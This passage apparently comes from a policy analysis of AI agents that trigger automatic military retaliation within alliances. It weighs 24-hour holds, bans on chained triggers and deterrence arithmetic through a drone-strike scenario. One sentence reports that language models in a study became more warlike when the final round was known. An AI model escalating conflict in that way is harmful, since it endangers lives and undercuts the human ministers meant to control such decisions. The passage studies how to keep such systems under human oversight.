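An attacker can exploit any of these limits. If the trigger counts only attacks that kill at least ten people, X can kill nine. X might read the threshold as permission for smaller attacks, much as the Chinese players in RAND's wargame looked for a target that the automatic missile defenses did not cover. The allies could add up X's attacks over a month, so that several small ones count as a large one. They could also make clear that ministers may still respond to attacks below the threshold.

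Striking during a pause is more tempting if X can keep what it takes. In the earlier game, X gained 3 if B stayed out and lost 5 if B fought. Suppose a 24-hour delay lets X seize something it values at 2 and keep it even if B fights later. To deter X, B's response must then be at least 50 percent likely, instead of 37.5 percent. If the prize is worth 4, the required likelihood rises to 75 percent. At 5 or more, even a certain response doesn't deter X, because the prize makes up for the loss.

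The best reply is to pause only retaliation. B's interceptors can shoot down missiles over A from the first minute without striking X. If they deny X four fifths of a prize worth 4, the likelihood of retaliation needed to deter X falls from 75 percent to about 42 percent. Other protective steps can also be automatic. Benjamin Zala, in Erskine's collection, would let governments use AI warnings for purposes such as working out how forces can evade an attack, but would limit other uses. B could scatter its aircraft at the first alarm and bring them back if the alarm proved false.

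This works less well when X sends tanks or when the interceptors run out. It also assumes that B can still retaliate the next day. Hiding or protecting launchers may therefore do more to make a pause safe than better software would.

### The drone attack with a 24-hour hold

In the earlier scenario, a drone from X hit a fuel depot in A at night. If B and C had to wait 24 hours before retaliating, their agents would strike at the end of that period unless ministers cancelled the attack.

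1. At 02:02 the agents of B and C find that the conditions for a response hold. They start the clock and tell their ministers, X and Y.
2. By 02:03 allied air defenses over A are on automatic.
3. During the morning investigators collect the wreckage. X says that the drone strayed and offers its flight records.
4. By evening B and C have to decide whether they believe X.
5. At 02:02 the next day the hold ends. If nobody has canceled, missiles hit the launch site at 02:08.

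If the drone did stray, B and C will probably find out in time, and no further country enters the war. If X attacked deliberately but on a small scale, it has a day to move its drones, so B may destroy an empty launch site. X might also use the day to offer compensation. But if diplomats need ten days on average to settle a real dispute, they have only about a 10 percent chance of doing it in 24 hours. The hold is therefore much more useful for catching errors than for settling disputes.

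A full-scale attack is a harder test for the hold. Scharre estimates that a missile exchange might be over within ten hours, whereas even a fast ground invasion would take days. The hold would therefore keep B out of the whole missile exchange, but B could still help A against the invasion. The allies could end the hold early if X fired more than 20 missiles, but X might then stay under the limit by firing 19. Counting all missiles fired since the first attack would at least end the hold if X fired 19 every hour.

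The countdown is also dangerous. Language models became more warlike when the last round was known in advance, and traders may sell before an expected halt. X's generals might likewise attack B's launchers in the twenty-third hour. B could make the end less predictable by choosing a secret length between 18 and 36 hours, but X and the mediators would then be less certain how long they have.

The hold also does not delay Y's response. If B strikes at 02:08 on the second day, Y's agent still strikes B nine minutes later, and the war spreads as fast as before. Y would need its own hold to delay that strike.

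### The same attack with a ban on chained triggers

In the next case there is no hold, and each alliance's first automatic response locks all its other triggers. At 02:08 B hits the launch site and C disables X's drone network. If only A, B and C have adopted the ban, Y's agent strikes B at 02:17 as it did originally. A and C must then ask their ministers before attacking Y. All five countries are in the war by then, so the ban has kept none of them out. It has prevented a further round of strikes and would stop any other allies of A, B and C from joining automatically.

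The result is much better if Y adopts a version of the ban that covers the other side's automatic responses. Y's agent cannot tell whether a machine or a minister ordered the strikes on X, so Y would need a rule based on something the agent can observe, such as the order of events. Under such a rule, if an attack has come from X's territory within the past day, strikes on X do not set off Y's trigger, and Y's ministers decide what to do. Y is then still at peace at 02:17, and diplomats have time to keep the peace. But the ban has not helped X, which has lost a launch site even if its drone only strayed.

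B could abuse such a rule by falsely claiming a drone attack and then bombing X while Y's trigger was locked. Y would probably insist that its trigger stay locked only if the strikes on X were few and hit the launch site or other military targets. Y could check this by counting the explosions and seeing where they were, but it could not observe lines of code in the same way.

With both the hold and the ban in place, no ally would enter before 02:08 on the second day, and Y would enter only if its ministers chose to. A would have to survive the first day of an invasion with its own army and its allies' interceptors. A government next to a much stronger enemy might refuse to join an alliance on those terms.
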